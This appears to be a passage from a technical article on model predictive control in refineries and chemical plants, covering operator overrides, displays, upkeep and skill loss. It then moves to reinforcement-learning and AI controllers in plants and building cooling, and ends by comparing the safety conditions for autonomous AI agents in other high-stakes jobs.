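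An operator who sees an unexpected move has to decide quickly whether to overrule the controller, and may not be able to tell whether the move is a mistake. Krebsbach and Musliner put the cost of some disruptions at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If, for example, overruling a correct move costs $5,000 in lost production and leaving a bad one alone causes a $200,000 disruption, overruling saves money on average when more than about one surprising move in 40 is bad. Intervening can therefore be sensible even when most of the moves an operator overrules are correct.

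The calculation changes if the operator leaves the controller off for a week, and it leaves out the mistakes people make in manual control. Krebsbach and Musliner describe operators who accidentally typed 99 instead of 9 for a valve position. The control system applied the value at once, and the disruption could last for hours. Plants can reduce needless overrides by making the controller's surprising moves easier to understand, and by asking operators to return the unit to the controller once they have checked the move.

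### Leaving everything to the controller

Forbes and colleagues list a second bad outcome, in which the operator hands all responsibility to MPC and blames it for every problem. Muir and Moray's results help explain how this could happen, because the more people trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Operators may therefore be paying the least attention to a controller when it makes its first serious error after months of working well.

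Bainbridge argued that asking people to monitor automation was unrealistic. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers install a computer because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She called this an "impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

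Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it until it can correct no further. The ethane column at Burnaby fits this description reasonably well. The steam had been rising for hours before the feed dropped, and an operator watching mainly the feed would have had no warning. She wanted the automation itself to report unusual movements. For MPC, that could mean an alarm on an MV that has moved a long way in one direction, even if every CV is within its limits.

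*Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* reports that plants seldom let MPC and optimizer packages act fully automatically, and that the operator checks and implements their results. This advisory mode cannot describe most refinery MPC, which sends setpoints to the PID loops every minute. It would also give the operator the task that Bainbridge considered impossible, since nobody can check 20 new setpoints a minute for a whole shift.

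### Displays for a controller with 40 variables

The screens of early commercial controllers made the controllers hard to follow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* reproduces a screen for a single CV, the temperature of a cracker's regenerator bed. It has about 30 fields, including the current and predicted values, several versions of each limit, and weights and coefficients for the optimizer. Another screen shows the gains of 15 CVs against 11 inputs as a grid of numbers.

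In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) used cognitive task analysis to study what operators had to notice, understand and decide when they worked with MPC. They concluded that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control. *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), a patent document for a similar new display, gives some reasons. Users had to read a value and its limits as separate numbers and work out the distance between them. They usually had to go to another screen to change a limit. Generally only engineers, not operators, made much use of the gain tables.

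The redesigned display gave each variable a small gauge that showed its current value against the operator's limits and the wider hard limits that engineers had set. Symbols marked values close to or past a limit, valves that were fully open or closed, and variables that the optimizer was trying to raise or lower. An overview showed recent trends and warnings, and users could try out a change before making it.

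The patent also describes an indicator that compares the number of MVs still free to move with the number of CVs at a limit or setpoint, which shows whether the controller has enough free MVs to control those CVs. On Boder's clamped cracker, it would have shown that almost no MVs were free.

Guerlain and colleagues argued that good displays could make MPC much easier to work with and improve people's understanding of it. It is hard to tell how much their own display helped in practice. Elnawawi and colleagues learned from industry contacts that plants had adopted it less widely than expected, and they found many of the same problems in commercial software almost 20 years later.

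Their own proposal, aimed mainly at engineers, was a colored map with one row per variable and time running from left to right. It replaced the usual method of investigating a fault, which was to plot each variable with its target and two limits. For the Burnaby cracker, that meant more than 400 lines. The map's colors show whether a variable was free, at its upper limit, at its lower limit or given up by the optimizer. To investigate the drop in feed, they removed every variable whose color had not changed, which cut 108 variables to about 30. They then grouped similar rows, looked up which of the remaining variables affected the feed and traced the drop to the ethane column within minutes.

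They already had the plant engineers' explanation to check against, and they asked engineers for informal comments but ran no formal usability test. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, Ranjan and Kaisare wrote in 2020 that few studies had tried to measure the difficulties operators have with MPC. They built a simulated plant for this purpose, with two reactors, a separator, ordinary PID loops and an MPC controller above them. It records every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye trackers or brain-activity sensors. Comparing the old tables directly with the new gauges, using the same faults and experienced operators, would help settle whether displays reduce needless overrides.

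Forbes and colleagues also suggest simpler steps. Plants can show operators where the controller expects to take the process, highlight the limits that keep a controlled variable from reaching its target, and discuss examples such as the paper machine before a similar case comes up at night.

### Who should be able to change the limits

Most plants let operators change the limits on manipulated and controlled variables and drop noncritical ones. A few sites lock most limits, so operators can only switch the controller on or off and change the few limits they need to run the unit. Boder sets out the arguments for both approaches.

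Locking the limits prevents operators from clamping the controller. It also exposes problems, because an operator who dislikes what the controller is doing has to switch it off, and engineers then have to find out why. A clamped controller can stay that way for months without anyone investigating. But locked limits may discourage good operators from thinking about which limits matter, and they are best placed to notice a wrong one.

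Locking limits can also force an operator to switch off the whole controller over a small problem. If a single valve is sticking, an operator who can change limits can hold that valve still and leave the rest of the controller running. With locked limits, the operator may have to switch off the controller and coordinate the unit by hand. A site with an engineer on call at night can therefore lock more limits than one where the operator must wait until Monday for help.

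Engineers' hard limits can stop operators from widening a variable's range too far, but not from narrowing it by clamping. A plant could let operators clamp any variable for one shift, ask for a short reason, and restore the old limit unless someone renews the clamp, much as the standards require for bypasses of safety trips. If a faulty meter led to the clamp, it may still be faulty when the old limit is due to return, so the next operator should have to confirm the change.

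### Who looks after the controller

A controller can lose its value even if nobody touches its limits. Heat exchangers foul, feedstocks change and valves wear, so its model fits the plant less and less well. Market changes can also cause problems. *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), by David Shook of the software company Matrikon, gives the example of a plant that sold everything it could make when it installed MPC. When demand later falls, the goal becomes cutting costs at a lower production rate. The best operating point then lies at a different set of limits, which the engineers probably never tried during commissioning, and the controller may perform badly there.

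According to Shook's article, MPC applications commonly deliver only half of their original value within three years. In its breakdown, a quarter fail within months, 40 percent fail within about three years because of inadequate support and no monitoring, another quarter keep delivering reduced benefits, and 10 percent improve with adequate support and online monitoring. Matrikon had an interest in these figures because the article recommended the kind of monitoring software that the company developed. The failure rates are also hard to reconcile with the average time in use that the article gives, which is 86 percent in a Shell survey and 77 percent in a study of ethylene plants. If two-thirds of controllers had failed and stayed off, the average could not have been above about 35 percent. "Fail" may therefore include controllers that are on but earning little, or that engineers later repaired.

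In a survey of Japanese companies that Kano and Ogawa published in 2010, 33 percent of MPC users named responding to performance deterioration as a major problem, according to Forbes and colleagues. The percentage is of users, so it doesn't measure what share of controllers had deteriorated or by how much. It does show that the problem was common among companies with no monitoring product to sell.

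The people who could fix a controller had often left. According to the Oil & Gas Journal article, managers tended to assume that the project team would look after the controller, but the team's engineers usually moved on, often with little or no overlap with their successors. Companies also cut their engineering and maintenance staff, and one technician might be responsible for several hundred PID loops. McMillan and Weiner recalled that after they left their plant, the controls they had installed stayed online, but innovation mostly stopped and the benefits became harder to see.

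Plants could reduce their dependence on experts by keeping the models simple. Many engineers describe each response with only three numbers: its final size, delay and speed. Forbes and colleagues accept that this loses some accuracy, but a non-specialist can check whether the numbers make sense and adjust them by hand. A complex model may fit better at first, but it is little help if plant staff are afraid to change it years later.

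Retesting also became easier. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, engineers tested a reformer, a unit that raises the octane of gasoline, while its MPC controller kept running. Software made small changes to seven inputs at once, varied the size of the changes during the test and tried to keep the unit within its limits. The test took about four days, much less than the original test, which was done with the controller off. Engineers began fitting models after the first day, and the software rated each model from 1 to 5.

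An engineer still had to choose which data to use and decide whether a new model made physical sense. Forbes and colleagues thought engineers would still be needed for this as the software improved. An engineer who doesn't know why the process has changed can't support the updated controller, and most chemical processes change slowly enough that there is time to find out.

Somebody also has to notice that a new test is needed. In 2015, Forbes and colleagues found that responsibility for monitoring was often vague and that industry had no standard way of doing it. They describe three levels:

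| Who | What they look at | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Operations support | Service factors, variables stuck at limits, PID loops | Daily to weekly |
| Specialist engineers | Quality of the models and estimates, economic results | Monthly to quarterly |
| Managers | Use of the controllers and money earned | Every three to six months |

Saudi Aramco organized its more than 100 controllers at 20 facilities in this way. A small central group of experienced engineers handled the specialist and management levels, and engineers at each site did the frequent checks. The company's engineers saw clearly better use of MPC at sites where operators had attended basic training and talked regularly with engineers. This was not a controlled comparison, and a well-run site would probably have both better operator training and communication and better use of MPC anyway.

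The PID loops beneath the MPC controller need the same attention. The Oil & Gas Journal article cites studies in which 40 to 80 percent of them could be significantly improved. If an engineer retests the MPC model while a valve is sticking, the new model will include the fault.

### What the service factor misses

A service factor is easy to calculate, and managers can compare it across sites. An average of 77 percent means a controller is off for 84 days in a year of continuous running, and 86 percent means it is off for 51. Statoil expected its controllers to reach at least 99 percent in normal operation, which allows less than four days off.

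But a clamped controller still counts as on. Suppose a controller has ten MVs and a service factor of 95 percent, but operators have clamped six of the MVs. Multiplying the service factor by the share of MVs still free to move gives 38 percent. Rewarding a high service factor may even encourage clamping, because operators who dislike the controller can leave it on and narrow its limits.

Engineers have better measures, but these need more interpretation. Elnawawi and colleagues describe charts, developed by Kozub in 2002, of how often each MV is free and how often each CV is at a limit. If a CV never reaches a limit, the controller is not pushing it anywhere. An MV that is always at a limit cannot help with control, but the chart does not show why it is there. A cooling valve may be fully open because the optimizer has correctly set it for maximum cooling, or it may be at 60 percent because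 an operator clamped it there.

Comparing the operator's limits with the engineers' limits would separate these cases. In the earlier example, the operator held the feed rate between 100 and 101. If the engineers allowed 80 to 130, the controller would have 2 percent of its range. A plant could report this figure next to the service factor for each important MV. Someone would still need to ask the operator about low figures, since some clamps are justified.

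Managers care most about how much money a controller makes, which becomes harder to estimate with time. Forbes and colleagues point out that after a few years the plant has changed so much that its performance before MPC is no longer a fair baseline. Switching the controller off for a while would give a new baseline, but few managers would want to give up the profit.

### Keeping the skill to take over

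The longer a controller runs without trouble, the less practice its operators get. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. That operator has to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

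Operators also lose track of the current state of a process when it runs automatically. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation. Krebsbach and Musliner add that a unit taken over from MPC is hard to handle because it is close to several limits at once. They described advanced control as all or nothing. By then several products let operators drop single variables, but in an upset operators seem to have treated it as all or nothing anyway.

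Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, quotes Richard McCormick, whose company had installed such controllers since the 1990s, as saying that operators "easily and quickly" lose their feel for how far to move the manipulated variables once MPC is out of service. Amazu, Abbas and colleagues, who surveyed control rooms, also describe operators as doing less manual control than before and facing more mental load, for instance from growing numbers of alarms. At several sites that Husøy and colleagues visited, control room operators worked regular shifts out in the plant to keep their knowledge fresh. This helps them understand the equipment but does not give them practice at the console.

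McCormick considered realistic simulators the best remedy but thought them too expensive for most users and hard to maintain. Bainbridge had suggested that much simpler ones could teach the basic behavior of a process, and that only practicing fast reactions required a realistic simulator. Distillation columns respond over many minutes, so a simple simulator might preserve much of the skill McCormick had in mind. Plants with MPC already have a simulator of sorts, because engineers simulate a controller before they commission it. But the linear model in that simulation describes normal operation, and operators most need practice with startups, failed pumps and flooded columns.

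Operators also need feedback to learn from practice. Krebsbach and Musliner repeatedly saw operators cause disruptions by departing from written procedures. One example was closing a valve in two large steps instead of gradually over half an hour. A trainer had recorded the same mistakes but told Krebsbach and Musliner that he would not raise them with the operators, to avoid offending them. An operator might therefore never learn what had caused a disruption.

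Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If that period were half an hour in an eight-hour shift, the controller would be off about 6 percent of the time, limiting its service factor to 94 percent. Statoil's 99 percent service factor would leave less than five minutes per shift. Plants that want this practice would have to record it separately from other time off, or it would lower their reported service factor.

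## Learning controllers and AI systems in plants, 2016 to 2026

Even plants with good MPC left some jobs to operators because no controller they had tried could do them. On a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In January 2022 they handed both valves to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which means it had learned the job by trial and error, in this case on a simulator. The controller was still in use more than four years later. Other companies have since announced AI systems that advise operators, draft their shift reports or respond to upsets, and several of these systems leave every control action to a person.

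### How a learned controller differs from MPC

Each plan that MPC calculates includes predictions, such as the pressure in 20 minutes, which an engineer can see and later check. A reinforcement-learning controller does most of its calculating before it is installed in the plant. A training program tries actions on a simulator, receives a score called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. The result, which is installed in the plant, is a function that turns the current measurements into a valve position. In its simplest form, this function contains no predictions and no list of limits, so an engineer can see which valve it moved but not what effect the move was meant to have.

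The simplest way to train such a controller to stay within a limit is to subtract points for breaking it. Suppose each unit of steam saved earns 1 point, and letting the liquid level leave its range loses 50. An action that saves 2 units and has a 3 percent chance of pushing the level out of range earns 2 points and loses 1.5 on average, so training favors it. With a penalty of 100, the average loss is 3 points and training discourages it. Soft limits in MPC also penalize violations, but an engineer can change an MPC weight and see the new plan a minute later, while a learned controller generally has to be retrained. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose group at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology helped develop the Yokkaichi controller's algorithm, called the design of the reward the key to the method.

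Training also covers only the conditions the simulator can reproduce. If pumps never fail in the simulated column, the controller isn't trained for that fault, but it will still output a valve position when a real pump fails.

### A filter between the controller and the equipment

Engineers can also check each action before it reaches the equipment. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a filter in enough detail to follow. Their team, from Google, its AI lab DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane, controlled the machines that chill water for air conditioning at a university and a commercial building. The program went through these steps every five minutes:

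1. It read 50 measurements and generated about 100,000 candidate actions. Each action specified 12 things, such as a water temperature or whether a chiller should run. The program generated only candidates that met all 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use for each candidate, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited measurements would reach. The networks had the same design and data but started from different random values, so they disagreed most where the data were thin.
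3. For each limit, the program took the average prediction and added a multiple of the spread between the networks. If the total was over the limit, it discarded the candidate.
4. It normally chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the spread. Occasionally it favored an uncertain candidate instead, to collect new data.
5. The building's own control system checked the chosen action and could change it. If no action was safe, the conventional control rules took over again, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

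Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45 degrees Fahrenheit, and the program adds the spread once. The numbers here are invented.

| Candidate | Highest temperature, average + spread | Passes? | Energy use (kW), average + spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 + 0.6 = 45.2 | No | 400 + 10 = 410 |
| B | 44.2 + 0.3 = 44.5 | Yes | 420 + 10 = 430 |
| C | 44.0 + 0.5 = 44.5 | Yes | 415 + 30 = 445 |
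| D | 43.0 + 0.2 = 43.2 | Yes | 450 + 5 = 455 |

Candidate A would use the least energy, and its average prediction is within the limit, but the networks' predictions for it differ too much, so the program chooses B. When the program explores, which works like a small, continuous step test, it subtracts the spread from the energy figure instead of adding it. It would then most likely choose C, which might use as little as 385 kW.

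Luo and colleagues state the main assumption, that the filter keeps measurements within their limits only if the prediction model is correct. The spread shows only how much the networks disagree, so it can miss errors they share. If the temperature sensor reads one degree low, all the networks learn from the same false readings and agree. Candidate B then passes at a predicted 44.2 degrees while the water reaches 45.2. Some sensors on the real chillers had drifted in this way, although the controller learned to correct for part of the error.

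The predictions also have to change with the action. The historical data came from fixed rules that had used the same settings for months, so the first networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the other measurements. Their average error was low, but a filter built on them would predict almost the same temperature for every candidate action and pass nearly all of them or none. The team caught the problem with tests much like the gain checks for MPC. For example, they changed a setpoint by half a degree in the model and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by about the expected amount.

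The list of limits also has to be complete. The building managers could recognize a violation, but they had never needed to write down every limit exactly. Some of their limits contradicted each other, so no action could satisfy them all, the same infeasibility problem that MPC engineers had met in the 1980s. Other limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too.

The team tolerated small violations because it found that it could not guarantee future measurements. In one trial, the learned controller stayed within the limits about as often as the conventional one. That standard is reasonable for most air-conditioning limits, but it would not be enough for a furnace whose tubes can rupture, where the plant would still need a separate automatic shutdown system.

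### Cooling, from advice to direct control

The filter was developed from a system that Google had built to cool its data centers. Overheating is less dangerous in a data center than in a chemical plant, but Google described the handover from people to the controller more openly than most plant owners do.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an AI system for cooling data centers that began in 2016 by making recommendations. Operators reviewed these and carried out the ones they accepted. They learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the load over more machines saved energy, but found that following them took too much effort. They asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers.

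Every five minutes the AI system collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded those it had low confidence in. The cloud program checked the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system then checked the action again against its own limits. If the AI system broke a limit, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could switch from AI control to the conventional rules at any time.

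Google also limited the system to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. MPC installers had started new controllers in much the same way.

Gamble and Gao report that the data centers' cooling efficiency was 12 percent above its earlier level when direct control began and about 30 percent above it nine months later. Training data grew about sevenfold over the same period. Because the baseline was earlier performance, the gains may include the effects of other changes.

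The two building trials allowed a fairer comparison. The learned controller and Trane's conventional rules ran the chillers on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial building. Trane had tuned its conventional rules beforehand, which probably made the savings smaller than at an ordinary site. The learned controller saved least in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the controller had few choices.

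This is the kind of on-and-off trial that the published MPC projects at Kårstø and BASF lacked, but it still came from the developers. The independent 2026 survey counts the two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but classifies them as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It excludes Google's data centers because no public primary source had established that their controller was reinforcement learning rather than a form of predictive control.

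Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the one in the data centers, so the survey may be too strict. But the doubt is understandable, because both systems predict the result of an action and check it against limits, as MPC does. Unlike MPC, the building controller didn't calculate a series of future moves, and it retrained its networks every day on the latest data. At a plant under the 1992 US safety rule, an employer using a controller that changed itself daily would have to decide whether each new version needs a management-of-change review.

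### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The column in Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. It belonged to the chemical company JSR, which sold its rubber business, now called ENEOS Materials, in April 2022. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could suddenly upset the balance. Plant staff said they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with their ordinary and advanced controls.

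Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, developed its learning algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), with the Nara institute in 2018. The partners tried it on a set of three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated chemical plant in 2020. Yokogawa (2022) lists the steps that followed at JSR between August 2020 and February 2022.

Engineers built a simulator of the column, trained the controller on it, and compared the controller's proposed moves, including its responses to past problems, with records of past operation. They then ran it on live data and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said in a 2026 conference talk, reported by Control Global, that the team trained the model further if its behavior was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

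For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. If the advice came every 15 minutes, as the manual adjustments had, the operators would have reviewed about 17,000 recommendations. In his 1959 plan, Phister had expected this advisory stage to last days or weeks.

The controller then ran in closed loop for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Fixed rules limited its moves, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed in service. Operators could stop it at any time. Yokogawa reported that the column made only product fit for sale, and Sakura said that nobody had to take manual control.

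In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing "things with the valves that they had not thought of". Operators of MPC often switched the controller off in the same situation, but these operators asked first, and the AI stayed on. It probably helped that they had spent months reviewing its advice and had someone to call.

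Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of use. The controller had worked through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 degrees Celsius and used 40 percent less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control. That saving may not apply to all the steam used in the column. The companies compared the controller with past manual operation and did not describe an alternating trial like the one in the cooling study.

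Accounts differ on what happened after a maintenance shutdown in the spring of 2022. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant, and cites this as evidence of robustness. Yokogawa's later customer story says a modified, more stable version went into service that April. Both can be true if the old model would have worked and the engineers improved it anyway, but then most of the record comes from the new version.

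The controller keeps the level within 5 percent of its target by moving only two valves, which people used to move by hand. Unlike most MPC, it sets the valves directly instead of passing setpoints to PID loops. If it stops, an operator presumably has to take over the valves again, and after four years, few operators may have had much recent practice.

Sakura said that the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problems caused by the model. This customer account is better evidence than a sales brochure, but Sakura gave it at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the article that reported it. Sakura also said that the company does not want to replace PID or MPC where they work well, and that the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

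### From one column to a standard product

In October 2025, Yokogawa and Aramco announced a larger application at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated learning controllers directly run the acid gas removal process (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). This process washes hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with amine, a liquid regenerated with steam. Hydrogen sulfide is highly poisonous, so a control failure here could do more harm than one that only spoils a batch of product.

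Aramco and Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases, one part of the process at a time. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, tested them, and then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. The controllers reportedly cut amine and steam use by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent (Cook 2025). These are early company figures, announced while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

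On November 19, 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main control system, with AI control as a standard function, two days after announcing it in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). An AI-written summary on a French news site, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), adds that the learned controller runs inside the same station as the PID loops and that operators monitor it like one of them. If so, it will be easier to install, but operators who see it as one more loop may overlook that it can behave in ways a PID controller cannot.

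A plant that buys the function also needs a simulator to train it on. The project in Yokkaichi took 18 months, and few plants will spend that long on two valves. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a faster method that uses deep learning to build the simulator from two years of the plant's records.

Such a simulator can get cause and effect wrong when it is trained on records of manual operation, as the neural-network controllers of the 1990s could. If the simulator wrongly showed that reflux makes the product worse, training would reward cutting reflux, and the finished controller would cut it on the real column. Checks on the direction of each effect and months of human review could catch such an error. Yokogawa warns customers of a related product that training does not guarantee the best controller, and that the result depends on the equipment and the quality of the data.

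### Systems that advise

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, uses AI without giving it control. Its COMPAS system helps run plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, according to a description Evonik gave on November 16, 2026. One use is separating 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of similar molecules, which takes a lot of heat. Operators traditionally kept the 1-butene purer than required as a safety margin, which used extra energy.

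The team built a conventional simulation from physics and laboratory data and checked it against real operation. They then ran it for more than a million possible operating conditions and trained AI models to reproduce the results. A calculation that used to take hours now takes seconds. The company chose simulated data because its records covered only a fraction of the conditions a plant can be in. Simulated data also avoids the misleading correlations in plant records, but the AI models reproduce any error in the simulation.

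COMPAS shows its recommendation on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow it. The company reports that the initial applications used about 6 percent less steam per unit of product and emitted over 8.8 percent less carbon dioxide, and it forecasts a long-term potential of 9 to 18 percent. The savings depend on how often operators follow the advice, and Google's operators had found following similar advice tiring. A column's steady operating point changes more slowly than a data center's cooling load, so advice may remain practical for columns for longer.

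AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, have begun to enter control rooms in a similar role. In September 2026, the Texas company ControlRooms announced four agents, none of which moves valves, in a press release that Chemical Online published as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. One agent looks for unusual patterns across thousands of instruments before the ordinary alarms sound. Another suggests remedies from the plant's procedures and engineering documents. The other two record operators' spoken notes and draft the summary for the next shift.

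The company says its technology is running at more than 30 plants. Its most specific financial figure, $25 million in extra earnings for one customer by 2030, is a projection.

Advice of this kind can still affect safety. At Toledo in 2022, the night shift did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet of the gas plant's tower. A good automatic summary might have told them, but one that looked complete and left out the closure could have made them less likely to check. A useful trial would give the agents records of past upsets and count both the faults they found early and the important facts they missed.

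### Announcements of autonomous control rooms

Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition in June 2026 after a live proof of concept at Borouge International's plastics complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the system makes some decisions automatically as well as giving recommendations, and its agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Honeywell expects this to let less experienced operators run plants as well as veterans do and to let each operator cover more equipment.

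MPC always left abnormal situations to people. These are much harder to test for than steady operation, because each upset is different and a simulator imitates few of them well. If the system works, it could help with alarm floods like the one at Toledo, but if each operator then covers more equipment, the plant will have fewer people to take over when it fails.

Honeywell's chief of process automation said that the product brings autonomous control rooms into production. Borouge was more careful, describing a proof of concept with the potential for significantly higher efficiency and planning further work to demonstrate it. This is a trial and should not count as a deployment yet. The same caution applies to the Chinese control company SUPCON's announcement in November 2026 that its AI model TPT was helping Jingbo Petrochemical move towards autonomous operation (PR Newswire, *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道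 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行*, 2026).

Savings reported for the different systems cannot be ranked against each other, because each company compared its system with something else.

| Site | Who makes the move | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centers | The controller | About 30% of cooling energy | Earlier years |
| Two buildings with Trane | The controller | 9% and 13% of energy | Conventional rules on alternate days |
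| Yokkaichi column | The controller | 40% of steam for level control | Manual control |
| Fadhili gas plant | The controllers | 10–15% of amine and steam | Performance before installation |
| Evonik Oxeno | The operator | About 6% of steam per unit of product | Operation before COMPAS |

At a June 2026 industry panel, speakers from two technology suppliers agreed that AI would not replace process control systems or physics-based models. They thought that the Middle East was furthest along in adopting industrial AI, and that North American companies were more cautious, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them (summarized in Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1*, 2026).

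### What the official guidance asks for

On December 3, 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary, and BP was among the companies that contributed to it.

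The agencies are firmest about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they are not reliable enough and can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also note that developers usually build some randomness into the models, so the same input can produce different answers. This would make a safety function very hard to test, because a model that passed the test technicians give an ordinary trip might still respond differently the next time.

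For ordinary control, the agencies advise owners to limit AI that acts without a person in the loop, since problems can grow before operators notice them. Human review becomes less practical as settings change more often. Operators in Yokkaichi could review two valve settings every 15 minutes. Checking 12 chiller settings every five minutes would mean 3,456 checks a day, and a person approving them all would soon do so by habit. Where an AI system acts directly, the guidance suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and defined points at which a person steps in.

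The rest of the advice will be familiar to anyone who has run MPC. Owners should first ask whether established technology would do the job. They should test AI away from the live plant, watch for models that drift out of date, maintain operators' manual skills, and set the conditions under which the plant returns to non-AI control.

One of the agencies' recommendations is that logs identify each AI action separately from the actions of people and other machines. This would fix the gap in plant data that makes MPC's moves hard to trace after an accident.

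Formal standards are further behind. CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mostly address office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sets no requirements. Under IEC 61511, a plant can still put a learned controller in its ordinary control system and protect itself with separate trips, as it does with MPC.

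The hazard team then has to estimate how often the learned controller will cause a dangerous upset, and there is little evidence for the estimate. The Yokkaichi controller has run for about four years without a reported failure. A controller that failed once every 16 months on average would have about a 5 percent chance of running that long without a failure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a controller fails no more than once in ten years, the rate usually assumed for an ordinary control loop, would take about 30 years without a failure. Ten similar columns could accumulate 30 years of operation in three years, if their owners reported every failure and did not replace the model partway through.

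## What carries over to autonomous AI in other high-stakes work

Plants let MPC run because of the conditions around it, though they never had proof that it was reliable. Few of those conditions are specific to oil or chemicals. Companies already have AI agents writing and running software, and agents could in principle make decisions in power grids and hospitals. How far the plants' experience applies to each of these jobs depends on which of the conditions it shares.

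*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions for any controller, human or automatic. They come from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a pioneer of system safety, the study of how people, equipment and organizations together produce accidents. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, actions that can affect the system, measurements that reveal the system's state, and a model of how the system behaves. In MPC, a person can read all four: the limits, the MVs, the CVs and DVs, and the table of gains. Dobbe adds that someone who supervises an automatic controller also needs a model of the controller, which the operators lacked when they took a correct move on the paper machine for a mistake.

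Plants had four more advantages. Engineers could limit the size of each move the controller made, most units responded slowly, the PID loops could keep running without the controller, and the controller could not alter the safety trips.

### Seven conditions in three other jobs

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, reviewed the literature on AI in critical infrastructure and worker safety, mostly in November 2025, and found that views on where the field is heading still differed widely (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026). The ratings below are therefore only judgments about three imaginary jobs. In a grid control room, an agent sets the output of generators and batteries. On a hospital ward, an agent orders tests and adjusts drug doses. In a company's software operations, an agent reads logs, changes settings and installs new code to keep a service running.

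| Condition that helped MPC | Power grid | Hospital ward | Software operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, named actions | Holds | Can be engineered | Fails if the agent can run any command |
| Bounded moves | Holds | Can be engineered | Can be engineered for some actions |
| A model people can check | Can be engineered | Mostly fails | Can be engineered in part |
| Slow process | Holds until a fault occurs | Holds for many treatments | Fails unless someone adds delays |
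| Constant feedback | Holds | Fails for late side effects | Holds for outages, fails for data leaks |
| Return to a simpler controller | Can be engineered | Can be engineered if staff are present | Can be engineered for reversible changes |
| Protection out of reach | Holds | Can be engineered | Hard to engineer |

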